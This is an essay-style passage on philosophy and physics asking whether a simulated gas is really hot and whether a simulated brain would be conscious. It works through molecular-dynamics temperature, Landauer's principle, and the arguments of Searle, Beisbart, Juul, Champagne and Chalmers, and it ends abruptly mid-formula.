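# Real Heat and Real Minds in a Simulated World

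## What a simulation is, and the temperature of a simulated gas

A computer simulation is a physical process, usually in a digital computer, that somebody has set up so that its states track those of another system. That other system, such as a storm, galaxy, brain or furnace, is the simulation's *target*. The machine that runs the simulation, together with the world the machine is in, is the *host*. Scientists mostly use simulations to learn about their targets. Philosophers are interested in the simulated things themselves, particularly in whether a simulated object really has any of its target's physical properties and whether a simulated person would have a mind.

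Heat is a common example. Suppose a programmer simulates a furnace atom by atom and puts a simulated thermometer inside. It reads 1,200 K (kelvins count from absolute zero, so this is about 930 °C). An ordinary thermometer in the computer room reads 295 K, or 22 °C. Both instruments work, so the question is which one shows whether there is heat. A quantity is *measured from inside* if the instrument is part of the simulation, and *measured from outside* if the instrument is in the host's world. Measured from inside, the furnace is at 1,200 K. Measured from outside, there is no furnace, only a computer at a normal temperature for computers.

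David Gudeman compared simulated consciousness with simulated heat in a question on Philosophy Stack Exchange. He had heard the philosopher David Chalmers say in an interview that an accurate simulation of a brain would give rise to consciousness. But simulating the planets does not give rise to gravity, Gudeman wrote, and simulating the random motion of gas molecules does not give rise to heat. He asked whether there was any other process whose simulation produces the real effect, one that a bystander could detect without looking at the simulation's output. Consciousness in this debate means *phenomenal consciousness*, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to be a person with a burnt hand, but nearly everyone supposes there is nothing it is like to be a furnace.

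### Who is in the simulation, and what it tracks

Chalmers distinguishes two ways a person can be "in" a simulation in *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, a Nautilus excerpt from his book *Reality+* (2022). A *biosim* is a biological creature outside the simulation whose brain receives inputs from it and sends outputs back, like Neo in his pod in *The Matrix*. The word can also refer to the whole arrangement. In a *pure simulation*, everything that happens is simulated, including the inhabitants' brains, and only this kind raises the question of simulated minds. So far only biosims are within reach, because people know how to connect a person to a simulation but not yet how to simulate a person.

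A biosim who puts a simulated hand into the simulated furnace will feel pain if their brain is properly connected to the simulation. No one needs to doubt this, because the pain arises in an ordinary brain, and Chalmers uses that fact to set the problem of consciousness aside for a while. In a pure simulation, the program computes damage to simulated skin, then signals along simulated nerves, activity in a simulated brain, and finally a simulated scream, but whether anything feels pain is an open question.

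In *Are We Sims?*, Beisbart (2014) spells out what the word "track" in the definition of a simulation means for deterministic simulations. The computer passes through a series of physical states, each of which causes it to print a line of numbers. The numbers describe a state of the model that the programmer wrote down. Because any model leaves out detail, each model state stands for a class of states of the target. One mapping therefore links machine to model, and another links model to target. In a good simulation, both mappings preserve order, so when one machine state follows another, the matching target states occur in the same order. That is enough for someone to learn about the target by running the machine.

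The relation also requires quite little. The machine need not resemble the target, so a chip that tracks a furnace need not be hot when the furnace is. Beisbart then uses this point against the simulation argument, Nick Bostrom's statistical case for taking seriously the idea that we live in a simulation.

### A thousand argon atoms

Heat and temperature are different things in physics, although people often use the words interchangeably. *Heat* is energy that passes from one body to another because the two differ in temperature. A body contains energy, some of which may leave it as heat, but strictly speaking it does not contain heat. *Temperature* determines which way the energy passes. A simulated furnace can therefore be compared with a real one only if something in the simulation plays the part of temperature, and energy (or something that plays the part of energy) passes from hot simulated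 things to cold ones.

A furnace is complicated, so take a box of 1,000 simulated argon atoms. Physicists have simulated argon for decades, partly because its atoms do not bond and a simple force law describes them well. Schroeder (2015), in *Interactive molecular dynamics*, describes a small program of this kind, one that runs in a web browser (his is two-dimensional, but the method is the same in three). The program stores a position, a velocity and an acceleration for every atom. The force between two atoms comes from a standard formula for their potential energy at a distance r, the Lennard-Jones potential:

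u(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

Here σ is roughly the diameter of an atom and ε is the depth of the energy well that holds two neighbours together. The atoms attract each other weakly at a distance and repel each other strongly when close. At each time step, the program moves every atom according to its velocity and acceleration, updates the velocities by half a step, calculates the new forces and the accelerations they produce, and updates the velocities by the remaining half step. It may repeat this millions of times.

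Temperature appears nowhere in that list. As *Molecular Dynamics Study of Argon Flow in a Carbon Nanotube* (2023) points out, dynamics has no definition of temperature, and one has to borrow it from statistical mechanics, through a result known as the equipartition theorem. For N atoms free to move in three dimensions, in thermal equilibrium, the theorem relates the average total kinetic energy K to the temperature T:

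⟨K⟩ = (3/2)NkT

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. So the program adds up ½mv² over all the atoms, divides by 1,000, and reads off T. At 300 K the average kinetic energy per atom is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ J. An argon atom has a mass of about 6.7 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, so the velocities in any one direction must spread around zero with a standard deviation of 249 metres per second. Simulations do produce this: the 20,000 argon-like particles in *Molecular dynamics of partially confined Lennard-Jones gases* (2018) had a spread of 251.

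The theorem holds only in equilibrium, so the number that the program computes while the gas is still settling is not yet a temperature, which is why Schroeder puts the word in quotation marks. The number also fluctuates because there are so few atoms. If the box could exchange energy with larger surroundings, the fluctuation for 1,000 atoms would be about 2.6 percent, or 8 K in either direction at 300 K. *Simple Averages 2. Temperature*, a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, therefore distinguishes the "instantaneous kinetic temperature" from the thermodynamic temperature, which is an average. All of this is also true of real gases. The kinetic temperature of 1,000 argon atoms in a real box would fluctuate in the same way, and Newton's laws contain no term for temperature there either.

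A user can double every stored velocity with one command, since Schroeder's list of things a user should be able to do includes multiplying all the velocities by a chosen factor. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the average per atom rises fourfold, to 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ J, and the gas's temperature rises from 300 K to 1,200 K. It will stay there in a thin gas, where nearly all the energy is kinetic. In a liquid, some of the energy would go into pulling neighbouring atoms apart, and the temperature would drift down. Hardly anything changes on the chip. In the usual binary format, doubling a number raises its exponent by one and leaves its digits alone. The memory holds as many bits as before, and each time step takes about as much arithmetic. If the faster atoms force the programmer to use shorter time steps, the machine will do more work per simulated second, but its temperature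 will not rise by 900 K or by any amount related to 900 K.

The program looked up the velocity of every atom and took an average, which nobody inside the gas could do and a real thermometer does not do, so one could object to calling this a measurement from inside. But a simulation can contain a proper thermometer. *Teaching statistical physics by thinking about models and algorithms* (Tobochnik and Gould, 2007) describes one, called the "demon", which is one extra degree of freedom that can hold energy. The program proposes a random change to the gas. If the change would lower the energy of the gas, the demon takes the surplus; if it would raise it, the change goes ahead only if the demon has enough energy to supply the increase. After many such exchanges the demon is in equilibrium with the gas, and the spread of energies it has held gives the temperature. Its average energy is kT, about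 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 K and four times that at 1,200 K. The method replaces Newton's laws with random trial moves, so it is a different sort of simulation from Schroeder's, but the demon is part of the simulated system and measures the temperature by exchanging energy with the gas.

### Where the kelvins come from

The programs that do these calculations mostly do not work in kelvins. The input file for EM3, the program described in *Argon Atomistic Simulations with EM3, a New Molecular Mechanics Program* (Rohskopf, 2019), gives the atomic mass in kilograms, the temperature in kelvins, and ε and σ in joules and metres. Before the first time step, the program converts these into pure numbers, in units that make mass, ε and σ each equal to 1. The temperature becomes a reduced temperature, T* = kT/ε. For argon, 3 K becomes 0.025, and 300 K becomes about 2.5. *Towards trajectory-unsupervised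 physics-informed neural solvers for molecular dynamics* (Triantafyllos, Krokidas and Rekatsinas, 2026) reports running one of its argon boxes at a reduced temperature of 2.505, which is 299 K on Rohskopf's scale.

Converting the stored numbers back to kelvins requires choosing a gas, which the numbers don't determine. Schroeder lists one unit of temperature as 10.9 K for helium, 142 K for argon and 281 K for xenon. So a run at a reduced temperature of 2.5 is, bit for bit, the same run for helium at 27 K, argon at 355 K and xenon at about 700 K. Lecture notes from the CNRS, the French national research organisation, treat this as a convenience, since one calculation then serves for every fluid with this force law. Even for argon alone, the conversion is not quite fixed. The unit is about 120 K with Rohskopf's value of ε and 142 K with Schroeder's. Schroeder warns that ε can vary by 10 percent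 or more with the experimental data used to fit it.

The programmer's choice sets only the scale of the temperature. After the doubling, the gas is four times as hot as before, whichever gas it is. Two simulated bodies at the same temperature in one set of units are at the same temperature in all of them, and if one is hotter in helium kelvins, it is also hotter in xenon kelvins. There is no comparable choice to make with a real flask of argon, because relabelling the flask would not turn the argon into xenon.

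### A hot block against a cold one

So far the simulated gas has a temperature, or at least a number that can be used in some of the same ways, but heat requires a transfer of energy. Tobochnik and Gould ask students to imagine two simulated solids, one with fast-moving particles and one with slow ones, that are brought into contact. Particles at the boundary push on each other. On balance the faster ones lose energy and the slower ones gain it, and the net flow stops when the mean kinetic energy per particle is the same on both sides. The total energy per particle may still differ between the two solids, and so may the mean speed if the particles have different masses. Tobochnik and Gould therefore describe temperature as the quantity that becomes equal when two bodies come into thermal contact.

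da Silva, Rodriguez Salmon and Neto (2026), in *Intermediate Thermal Equilibrium Stages in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of two Bodies*, ran something close to this with argon. They put 400 atoms at 100 K on one side of a box four nanometres across and 400 atoms at 500 K on the other, with a thin sheet of carbon atoms between them. The two temperatures converged almost exponentially, with a relaxation time of 662 time steps. With a third, smaller body of 100 atoms at 300 K between the hot side and the cold side, the outer regions took about 2.5 times as long, because the energy now had to pass through the middle. If both halves of the simpler box settle at 300 K, the hot side has given up about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ J of kinetic energy in the simulation's units, and the energy went across because one side was hotter than the other. That is what the textbook definition of heat describes.

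Da Silva and colleagues are not entirely clear about their set-up. They write in one place that the total energy stayed constant while the two sides exchanged energy, and in another that a thermostat held the main run at 300 K. A thermostat could have produced the final average temperature. But the type they name rescales the velocities of all the atoms together, so the forces between the atoms are still needed to bring the hot half and the cold half to the same temperature.

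No instruction in the program makes them do this. Tobochnik and Gould recommend showing students the code so that they can see it contains no special force driving the system towards equilibrium. A programmer could fake the result. A video game, for example, may store the number 1,200 next to a picture of a furnace and subtract health points from anyone who walks into it. In the argon program, though, the cold block warms up because of how the simulated atoms interact. Somebody who had never heard of temperature could write the program and then discover by running it that hot things warm cold ones.

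### The heat of the machine

A computer gives off real heat when it runs a simulation, and neither side of the argument disputes this. A processor that draws 50 watts gives off 50 joules every second, while the kinetic energy of the whole simulated gas at 1,200 K comes to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J. But the processor's heat doesn't settle whether the simulated gas is really hot, because it depends on how much computing the machine does, and how wastefully, rather than on the temperature of the simulated gas.

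A simulation of cold atoms can heat the room more than a simulation of hot ones. The slowest part of Schroeder's algorithm is calculating the forces between pairs of atoms, and N atoms make N(N−1)/2 pairs. That is about half a million pairs per time step for 1,000 atoms and about fifty million for 10,000. So, without programming shortcuts, 10,000 argon atoms frozen at 3 K take about a hundred times as much work per step as 1,000 atoms at 1,200 K, and the same machine will give off correspondingly more heat over the run.

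One could still suspect that *some* host heat is unavoidable, so that a simulated fire always brings a little real warmth with it. Physics has a precise result on this. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that a computer which erases one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat into its surroundings:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 K. The reason is that erasure merges possibilities. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 becomes 0 whichever it was, while the laws of motion for the machine and its surroundings taken together never let two distinct states become one. The lost distinction has to turn up elsewhere, normally as heat. An experiment by Bérut and colleagues confirmed the bound in 2012, according to *Approaching Landauer's Bound In A Spin-Encoded Quantum Computer* (2023).

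The T in Landauer's formula is the temperature of the host's surroundings, so the minimum energy to erase a bit is the same whether the host is simulating fire or ice. Suppose that at each time step the argon program overwrites all nine stored numbers for each of its 1,000 atoms, at 64 bits apiece. Erasing those 576,000 bits takes at least 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ J per step, some 270 times the kinetic energy of the simulated gas at 300 K. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy use of modern computers at a billion times the bound.

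Yet the bound applies to erasure, and a computation need not erase anything. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that any deterministic computation can run as a series of logically reversible steps, each of which can be undone from its result, as long as the machine can keep a copy of its input. Bennett (2011) explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that the reversible version need not take much more time or memory than the original. On suitable hardware, the energy it dissipates per step approaches zero as the machine runs more slowly. Doubling all the velocities is already reversible, since halving them restores the old values. The ordinary time step is generally not reversible, because rounding can send slightly different states to the same stored number. A reversible program would have to keep the information that rounding discards. In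 Schroeder's program, if a user reverses every velocity, the gas should retrace its path, but it does so only for a short time before accumulated rounding errors make it diverge.

Some critics have argued that even reversible steps must each dissipate at least kT ln 2. Bennett responds with explicit models of mechanisms that dissipate less, and *Approaching Landauer's Bound In A Spin-Encoded Quantum Computer* cites an experiment that measured dissipation well below the bound in logically reversible operations. There are still practical obstacles. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that resetting the memory brings the dissipation back. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) finds that at any finite temperature, limiting the heat a reversible computer gives off also limits how fast it can compute. A nearly heatless simulation would therefore have to be slow,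 perhaps extremely slow.

Running a simulation slowly doesn't change measurements made inside it, because a simulated clock advances by time steps, not by the host computer's seconds. So the furnace could run slowly on a computer that barely warms the air around it, and the simulated thermometer would still read 1,200 K. Whether that reading is true doesn't depend on the computer's warmth.

### Two questions

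The first question the argon box leaves open is whether the inside reading measures heat. One answer is that the program only represents heat, as John Searle's remark that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn anything down suggests. The other is that the reading does measure heat, which follows from simulation realism, the view that objects in a simulated world and their properties are real.

The second question is whether consciousness is like heat in this respect. Gudeman asked for an effect that shows up without anybody consulting the output, but noticed that consciousness, if the simulation has any, might show up to the one who has it. Someone who thinks the two cases are alike will say the same about a simulated burn as about the simulated furnace. But someone could also hold that the furnace is truly hot and the pure sim with its hand inside feels nothing, or that the furnace is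 only numbers and the burn really hurts.

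## The view that a simulation only represents heat

On this view, the simulated furnace is hot in roughly the way a furnace in a novel is hot. The computer holds a very good description of something at 1,200 K, and people who can read it may learn a lot, but nothing in the computer or the simulation has that temperature.

### Searle's fire

The best-known statement of this view is a short passage near the end of *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle. Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the claim that running the right program is enough to give a machine a mind. Most of the article concerns his Chinese room, where a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols and gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding them. Searle then asks why anyone believed strong AI. He points out that nobody expects a simulated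 five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm to leave everyone drenched, or simulated lactation to produce milk. He sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To simulate a process, a computer needs only the right inputs and outputs and a program that turns one into the other.
2. A computer can do this for a fire or a rainstorm without producing any fire or rain.
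3. Minds are no exception.
4. So a computer that simulates understanding does not, just by doing that, understand.

Only premise 2 concerns heat. Searle gives no argument for it, because he expects his opponents to grant it. The obvious argument, that fires burn things and simulated fires don't, fails because a simulated fire does burn simulated things. When Searle says that a simulated fire won't burn down the neighbourhood, he means the neighbourhood outside the computer, and nobody disputes what we would measure there.

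More fundamentally, Searle also thinks that a computer's symbols have no meaning of their own, and that programmers and users supply any meaning they seem to have. If he is right, describing something as happening "inside the simulation" is only a way of interpreting the machine. The argon box gives this some support, because the same run could equally well represent argon, helium or xenon, each at a different temperature.

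In another of Searle's examples, a man simulates a brain by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Suppose he simulates the furnace instead. A simulation realist has to say that something going on in the plumbing is at 1,200 K, even though all the water is cold. That is hard to believe, but a cool chip raises the same difficulty. Anyone who accepts that a furnace simulated on a chip is hot has already accepted that the host's temperature is irrelevant.

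Searle allows that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. Presumably he would also allow that artificial fire, such as the flame from a struck match, is real fire. He denies only that running a program can produce thought or fire.

### Where to look for the wetness

One can answer Searle by accepting what he says about fire and denying that minds are like fires. Two years before Searle, Dennett (1978) made the same point about storms in an article on whether a computer could feel pain. He writes that nobody would expect to get wet or wind-blown near a good simulation of a hurricane, and that the point of a simulation is never to be indistinguishable from the thing it models.

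They disagree about minds. In The New York Review of Books, Searle reviewed a book by Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and quoted their description of the mind as "an abstract sort of thing" that does not depend on any particular physical embodiment. If minds are like that, a program could have one even though no program is ever wet. Someone who believes computers can have minds can therefore be as sure as Searle that the simulated furnace gives off no heat.

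The other answer is that a simulated storm does leave the computer room dry, but the room is the wrong level at which to look for wetness. The storm falls on simulated towns and simulated people, so that is where to look for the flood. This reply is usually associated with *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981), a dialogue between three students.

The reply also shows that Searle's observation proves less than it seems to, since a fire in Lisbon is still a fire even though it burns nothing in Oslo. But the reply doesn't establish that the simulated town is wet. When a flood in a novel drowns people, readers understand that they drown only according to the story. Someone who thinks simulations merely represent things will likewise take "in the simulation" to mean only "according to the simulation".

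So a defender of simulated wetness needs to find a difference between a simulation and a novel. One possible difference is that a novelist has to decide that the cellar fills with water, whereas the argon program's writers didn't have to decide that the cold block would warm up. This difference is real but may not be enough, because people are often surprised by what follows from a description, and working out the consequences of a description of heat doesn't obviously make anything hot.

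### No door between the gas and the room

Searle does not discuss the physics, but a stronger objection can be built on the link between temperature and thermal contact. If a thermometer settles at the same reading in two baths, no net energy will flow between the baths when someone connects them. This is why a single scale can cover furnaces, oceans and soup. Saying that a furnace at 1,200 K is hotter than a room at 295 K means that net energy will flow from the furnace to the room when someone opens the furnace door.

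The objection is that anything with a temperature has a place on the single scale that thermal contact defines, and that a simulated gas has no place on that scale and therefore no temperature. The simulated gas can't come into contact with the room, so nothing about the gas settles which way energy would flow if it did. Whether the gas is hotter than the room depends on the units used to read the stored numbers. In units for argon, the gas is at 1,200 K. In Schroeder's units, the same numbers describe helium at 92 K, which is far colder than the room.

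An engineer could connect the program to an electric hotplate and have it keep the plate at the temperature of the simulated gas, but this would not put the gas in thermal contact with the room. At 1,200 K the plate would glow, warm the room and burn anyone who touched it. If the engineer were careless, a simulated fire could start a real one. In thermal contact, however, one body loses the energy that the other gains. Here the energy comes from the mains, and the simulated gas stays at 1,200 K however warm the room gets.

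So the engineer adds bookkeeping that subtracts energy from the gas each time the plate gives some out, and a sensor that lets a warm room put energy back. The gas holds only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, which a one-kilowatt plate would use up almost instantly, so she also needs an exchange rate. At 10²² real joules to one simulated joule, the gas holds the equivalent of 250 kilojoules, enough to run the plate for about four minutes. Now the gas cools as the room warms and the two temperature readings approach each other, which from the outside looks very much like thermal contact.

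The direction of the energy flow still depends on her choices, whereas between two real bodies nobody chooses it. If she had labelled the gas helium, the program's temperature reading would have been 92 K, and energy would have flowed from the room into the gas instead.

A more careful engineer could avoid programming the direction. She could drive a tiny real piston with the force of every simulated collision and feed the piston's motion back into the program. But she would still have to choose how many newtons correspond to a given simulated force, and that choice would determine the temperature at which the piston settles. A heater can make a simulation dangerous without giving the simulated gas a temperature on the room's scale.

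The weaker step in the objection is the claim that there can be only one temperature scale. The simulated hot and cold blocks reach a common temperature, and a simulated thermometer can compare them, so the simulated bodies have their own scale, fixed by their own kind of contact, up to the choice of unit. The objection shows that it is meaningless to call the simulated furnace hotter than the computer room. This implies that the furnace has no temperature at all only if any two things with temperatures must be comparable.

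Inaccessibility alone doesn't settle whether the simulated gas is hot. Two galaxies may be so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them, and the gas in both is still hot. An objector can answer that the same laws cover both clouds of gas, so there is a fact about what *would* happen if they met, while no such fact connects the simulated gas to the room. That is a good answer, but "temperature" could still mean either a place on our scale or a place on any scale that works in the same way.

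For someone in a complete simulated universe, the choice would make little practical difference. Every thermometer its inhabitants could build would belong to the same scale as their furnaces. They could also raise the same objection against us and say that our furnaces have no temperature, since our furnaces could not warm anything in their universe.

### Tina's cat and the simulated galaxy

Other critics, writing about virtual reality, criticize Chalmers's view that virtual objects are real objects made of computational processes. Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, imagines Tina, a ten-year-old who asks for a cat for Christmas. Her parents give her a headset that shows her a cat, and when she presses a switch to pet it, it purrs. Most people would say that Tina got a headset and no cat, but on Chalmers's account her virtual cat exists.

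Tina's father works on scientific simulations, including some of how galaxies form. These start with particles of dark matter spread almost evenly through space, and gravity draws them into clumps that cosmologists treat as galaxies. Tina says that if the cat is real, then her father works with real galaxies. Beisbart thinks this follows. He finds nothing in Chalmers's arguments that makes it matter that the cosmologists don't wear headsets, usually can't interfere with a run once it has started, and use models that leave out nearly everything. The same reasoning applies to simulated molecules, including those in the argon box, and to massless levers and particles with no size. Beisbart doubts that anyone should want to say that all these things exist.

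He adds a more awkward case, in which a computer estimates an area by choosing points at random and counting how many land inside it. People could describe this as throwing pebbles at a target, although they usually don't. If the computer contains virtual pebbles, anyone can create more objects by telling stories about calculations. If it contains no pebbles because nobody has told that story, the existence of virtual objects depends on what the user thinks.

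A realist can answer by looking at what the calculation does. The random points have no effect on each other, so if the program skips one, the others land in the same places, and none of them bounces or comes to rest. The argon atoms do push each other. This gives a reason to count the atoms and not the pebbles that doesn't depend on what the user calls them. It helps less with the massless lever, which a realist may have to accept.

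Beisbart prefers to say that the cat and the galaxy belong to *fictional models*, imagined systems that would be concrete things if they existed. The computer produces descriptions of these systems. He also draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which children agree to count tree stumps as bears. The stumps determine how many bears are in the game, but nobody has to believe the bears exist. Similarly, images on a screen or states of the hardware could determine what is true of the simulated furnace. Since everyone already believes in the hardware, this account assumes fewer objects exist than Chalmers's, which Beisbart counts in its favour.

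The account suits Tina's headset well but a complete simulated universe less well, because make-believe requires someone to pretend. If nobody outside looks at the machine, nobody is treating its states as furnaces. The inhabitants, if they have minds, aren't pretending either. They find out that a furnace is hot the same way we do, by going near it. A defender of the fictional view could reply that an unread novel is still fiction. But someone imagined the novel's events, whereas a programmer who wrote only the laws and the starting state may never have imagined a furnace.

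Another of Beisbart's objections applies to simulations of any size. Chalmers wants virtual objects to have causes and effects in the physical world, so they should correspond to something in the hardware. But an ordinary computer has few processors and doesn't reserve one for the virtual cat. Beisbart thinks only certain aspects of the machine's changing state correspond to the cat, through a conventional and very complicated mapping. Calling an aspect of a process an object sounds to him like a category mistake.

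In *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020), Chalmers answers several critics, defends the claim that virtual objects are digital objects, and says more about the nature of data structures. An article on the *constitution of virtual objects* develops another version of virtual realism, in which something in the computer constitutes the cat without being identical to it, as clay constitutes a statue.

Heat may be an easier case for virtual realism than the cat. Temperature isn't an object, and even in a real flask of argon no single atom has it, so we shouldn't expect to find it in one part of the computer's memory. But the complaint that the mapping is conventional still applies, even if the simulation is made bigger or more detailed. Beisbart says his comparison with scientific simulations casts doubt on virtual realism but doesn't show that it is false.

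### What the program leaves out

In *Virtual Reality*, a reply to Chalmers, the video game writer Juul (2019) accepts that a virtual calculator can really calculate. But people can also use a real calculator as a paperweight, spread marmalade with it, short-circuit it or set it on fire. No virtual calculator allows all of that, because its designer programs only a few features and leaves the rest as fiction.

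Juul looks at a programming tutorial in which the player shoots targets with a laser. The laser consists only of whether the player has pressed the button and whether a straight line from the camera hits the target. A weak real laser of ten milliwatts emits about 3 × 10¹⁶ photons a second, about 3,000 times the number of arithmetic operations per second in Juul's generous estimate for a 2018 computer. Even with photons added, the simulated laser would be incomplete, because the photons would need dust to scatter from, and the simulated dust would also lack features of real dust. Juul calls virtual objects fictional "all the way down", but also half-real, because players can act on the parts that someone has programmed.

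This is a serious problem for heat in a typical game, where a furnace may only take away health points. The argon box does much better, but its atoms have no electrons and give off no light. At 20,000 K and ordinary pressure, most atoms in real argon would have lost at least one electron, while the simulated atoms would only move faster.

Whether such omissions matter depends on the property in question. A calculator that can't spread marmalade is still a calculator, because it can still calculate. Atoms that can't lose electrons fall short of being argon, but they can still pass energy from a hot region to a cold one until the two are at the same temperature. Many different things can have a temperature, including solids, gases and even light. So Juul gives good reason to deny that the simulated gas is argon, but less reason to deny that it is hot.

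Juul's argument also needs an original to compare with the copy. If the program's laws are all the laws there are in a simulated universe, then nothing in that universe has been left unimplemented. It may differ from ours without being incomplete. Juul is writing about virtual reality as people actually build it, out of ready-made cars and targets rather than particles. He thinks a full counterpart of even the simplest microscopic object is centuries away, and that designers shouldn't want one anyway. He also says that his points don't invalidate Chalmers's paper.

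### Machines, meals and holograms

Champagne (2024) makes a more sweeping case in *The Virtual isn't Real*. He grants that a simulation might fool everyone at a given moment, but argues that it would still differ from reality in at least five ways. The most relevant to heat is causation. He argues that a real cause acts on its effect, whereas in a simulation the computer produces both and arranges them so that one appears to cause the other. He compares this with two houses that get their electricity from the same city, where it would be silly to say that one house gets it from the other. Presumably he would also say that the simulated hot block doesn't warm the cold one.

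The comparison works for pictures on a screen, where one frame doesn't produce the next, but not for the argon. Your lights stay on if the neighbours switch theirs off, whereas the simulated cold atoms stop warming up if someone slows down the hot ones. This is because the hot atoms' stored velocities help determine what the processor writes for the cold ones. The influence passes through a processor, which perhaps matters, but the states of the hot and cold atoms are not independent effects of a common source.

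Champagne also bases an argument on the fact that simulations depend on machines. Somebody has to build the machine, so the real world is older than the simulation, and all machines eventually fail, so the real world will also last longer. On this view, reality is whatever remains when every machine has stopped. Champagne seems right that the simulated world depends on the real one, and this applies to a complete simulated universe as much as to a headset. But a property can depend on a machine and still be real. The cold in a freezer is real, although it began when somebody plugged the freezer in and will end when the compressor breaks.

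His argument about food is much stronger against headsets, and for a biosim it is decisive. A player can see and handle a virtual steak, but it contains no calories, and anyone who ate nothing else would die. In *The Matrix*, pipes have to feed the bodies in the pods. The same goes for warmth. A player who sits by a virtual fire all night in an unheated room will go on losing heat.

A pure sim has no body in the host's world to feed or warm. Its simulated stomach would break down simulated steak, and its simulated tissues would use the energy. Champagne denies that virtual reality can simulate digestion, but his examples show only that simulated food can't nourish a real body. The host needs electricity, which one could call its food, but that repeats the argument from dependence.

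Champagne's last argument is about classification. Bengal and Siberian tigers are two kinds of tiger, but he argues that a hologram of a tiger isn't a third kind. It belongs with other holograms, under artefacts, even if a viewer can't tell it from a real tiger. Simulated heat would likewise be a kind of simulation and not a kind of heat. Champagne admits that no argument compels anyone to classify things this way, and claims only that his other four differences make it the more reasonable choice.

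The hologram is a fair comparison for a furnace in a headset game, since both are surfaces with nothing behind them. The simulated argon differs from a hologram because it has moving atoms underlying its temperature. Some artificial things also belong to the same category as their natural counterparts. Light from a lamp is still light, although a holographic tiger isn't a tiger. Champagne's classification puts simulated heat with the tiger, but checking whether it belongs there first requires knowing what makes something heat.

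## The view that heat in a simulated world is real heat

Perhaps something counts as heat just because of what it does. In *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his 2022 book, Chalmers gives three arguments for simulation realism that suggest this view, although he writes about photons and space, not heat. He claims that if we are in a simulation, and always have been, the things around us are real and most of our ordinary beliefs about them are true. That would cover the kettle in your kitchen, but it doesn't obviously cover a furnace that you simulate on a laptop.

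### A world whose physics is made of bits

One argument goes back to *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), where Chalmers asks what would be true if he had spent his whole life connected to a computer simulation of a world. Beings outside our space and time would have made the physical world. Physical processes would consist of computations, at a level below quarks and electrons. And his mind would be outside the physical world, exchanging signals with it. (In a pure simulation this last part drops out.)

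He argues that none of this would make ordinary beliefs false. Many people believe both that God made the world and that chairs exist. Descartes thought his mind wasn't physical, but he could still be right that he had a body. Physicists discovered that chairs are quantum-mechanical at bottom without concluding that chairs don't exist. Finding that bits underlie chairs would be a similar surprise.

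Chalmers's *Précis* condenses this argument into two premises. If we are in a simulation, then someone created our world and it is made of bits. If someone created our world and it is made of bits, then most of our ordinary beliefs are true. Applied to heat, the argument implies that an ordinary belief such as "the kettle is hot" would still be true if we were in a simulation, and we would learn that the kettle's heat is made of bits.

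A critic can reply that a created world of bits might contain real physical processes, while a simulation contains only a simulation of them. Chalmers answers with two principles. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate the physical world, with an element for every particle, could turn out to underlie real physics. The second is that, for any computation that could underlie real physics, it makes no difference what carries it out or whether anyone intended it as a simulation. Someone who agrees with Searle that a machine's symbols mean nothing until a person interprets them will probably resist both principles.

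Chalmers also requires the computation to be connected in the right way to somebody's experiences. He writes that an isolated computation, with nobody connected to it, is "simply a simulation". The argon box does not meet this condition, so his argument does not support the claim that 1,000 simulated argon atoms on a laptop are hot.

The view that heat in a simulated world is real heat helps to defend the beliefs of people who live there. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accepted that most of their beliefs would be true, but thought that many of their beliefs about causes would be false, perhaps including the belief that the sun warms things. David Chalmers disagrees. He argues that one simulated thing affects another through the computer's own causal processes, so an inhabitant who says that the sun warmed a stone is right.

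### Whatever plays the part

The argument about photons is shorter:

1. Photons are whatever plays the photon role.
2. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play the photon role.
3. So if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities.

The reasoning about photons can be applied to heat by spelling out the role heat plays. Heat passes from hotter bodies to colder ones and stops when they are equally hot. It melts ice, boils water and makes the mercury in a thermometer expand. If we are in a simulation, some digital quantity does all this, so heat is that digital quantity.

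The history of science gives the first premise some support. In the 1780s many chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, that flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. They were right that boiling water is hot, even though they were wrong about caloric. They used "hot" for whatever property of the water scalded people and made the mercury in a thermometer rise, and this turned out to be the energy of its molecules.

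Hilary Putnam suggested that a brain in a vat may have true thoughts, because its words refer to the things in the computer that cause it to use them. This argument would support Chalmers's own conclusion, but he finds it inconclusive. Chemists' use of "phlogiston", their name for a substance they thought escaped from burning things, also had causes, yet the word referred to nothing. So if "heat" is to refer to something digital, that thing must both cause us to use the word and play enough of the role we expect of heat, as molecular energy did for people who believed in caloric.

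### Thermodynamics without the word "heat"

The third argument starts from structuralism about physics, the view that physical theories describe only how things are related and what they do. If our physical theories, including thermodynamics, are structural and true in an unsimulated universe, they are also true in a simulated universe with the same structure.

Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, explains the view with a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey devised for removing theoretical words from a theory. Here is a toy theory of heat: when two bodies touch, energy passes from the one with the higher temperature to the one with the lower, until their temperatures are equal. If T(temperature, energy) stands for that theory, its *Ramsey sentence* is

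∃φ ∃ψ T(φ, ψ)

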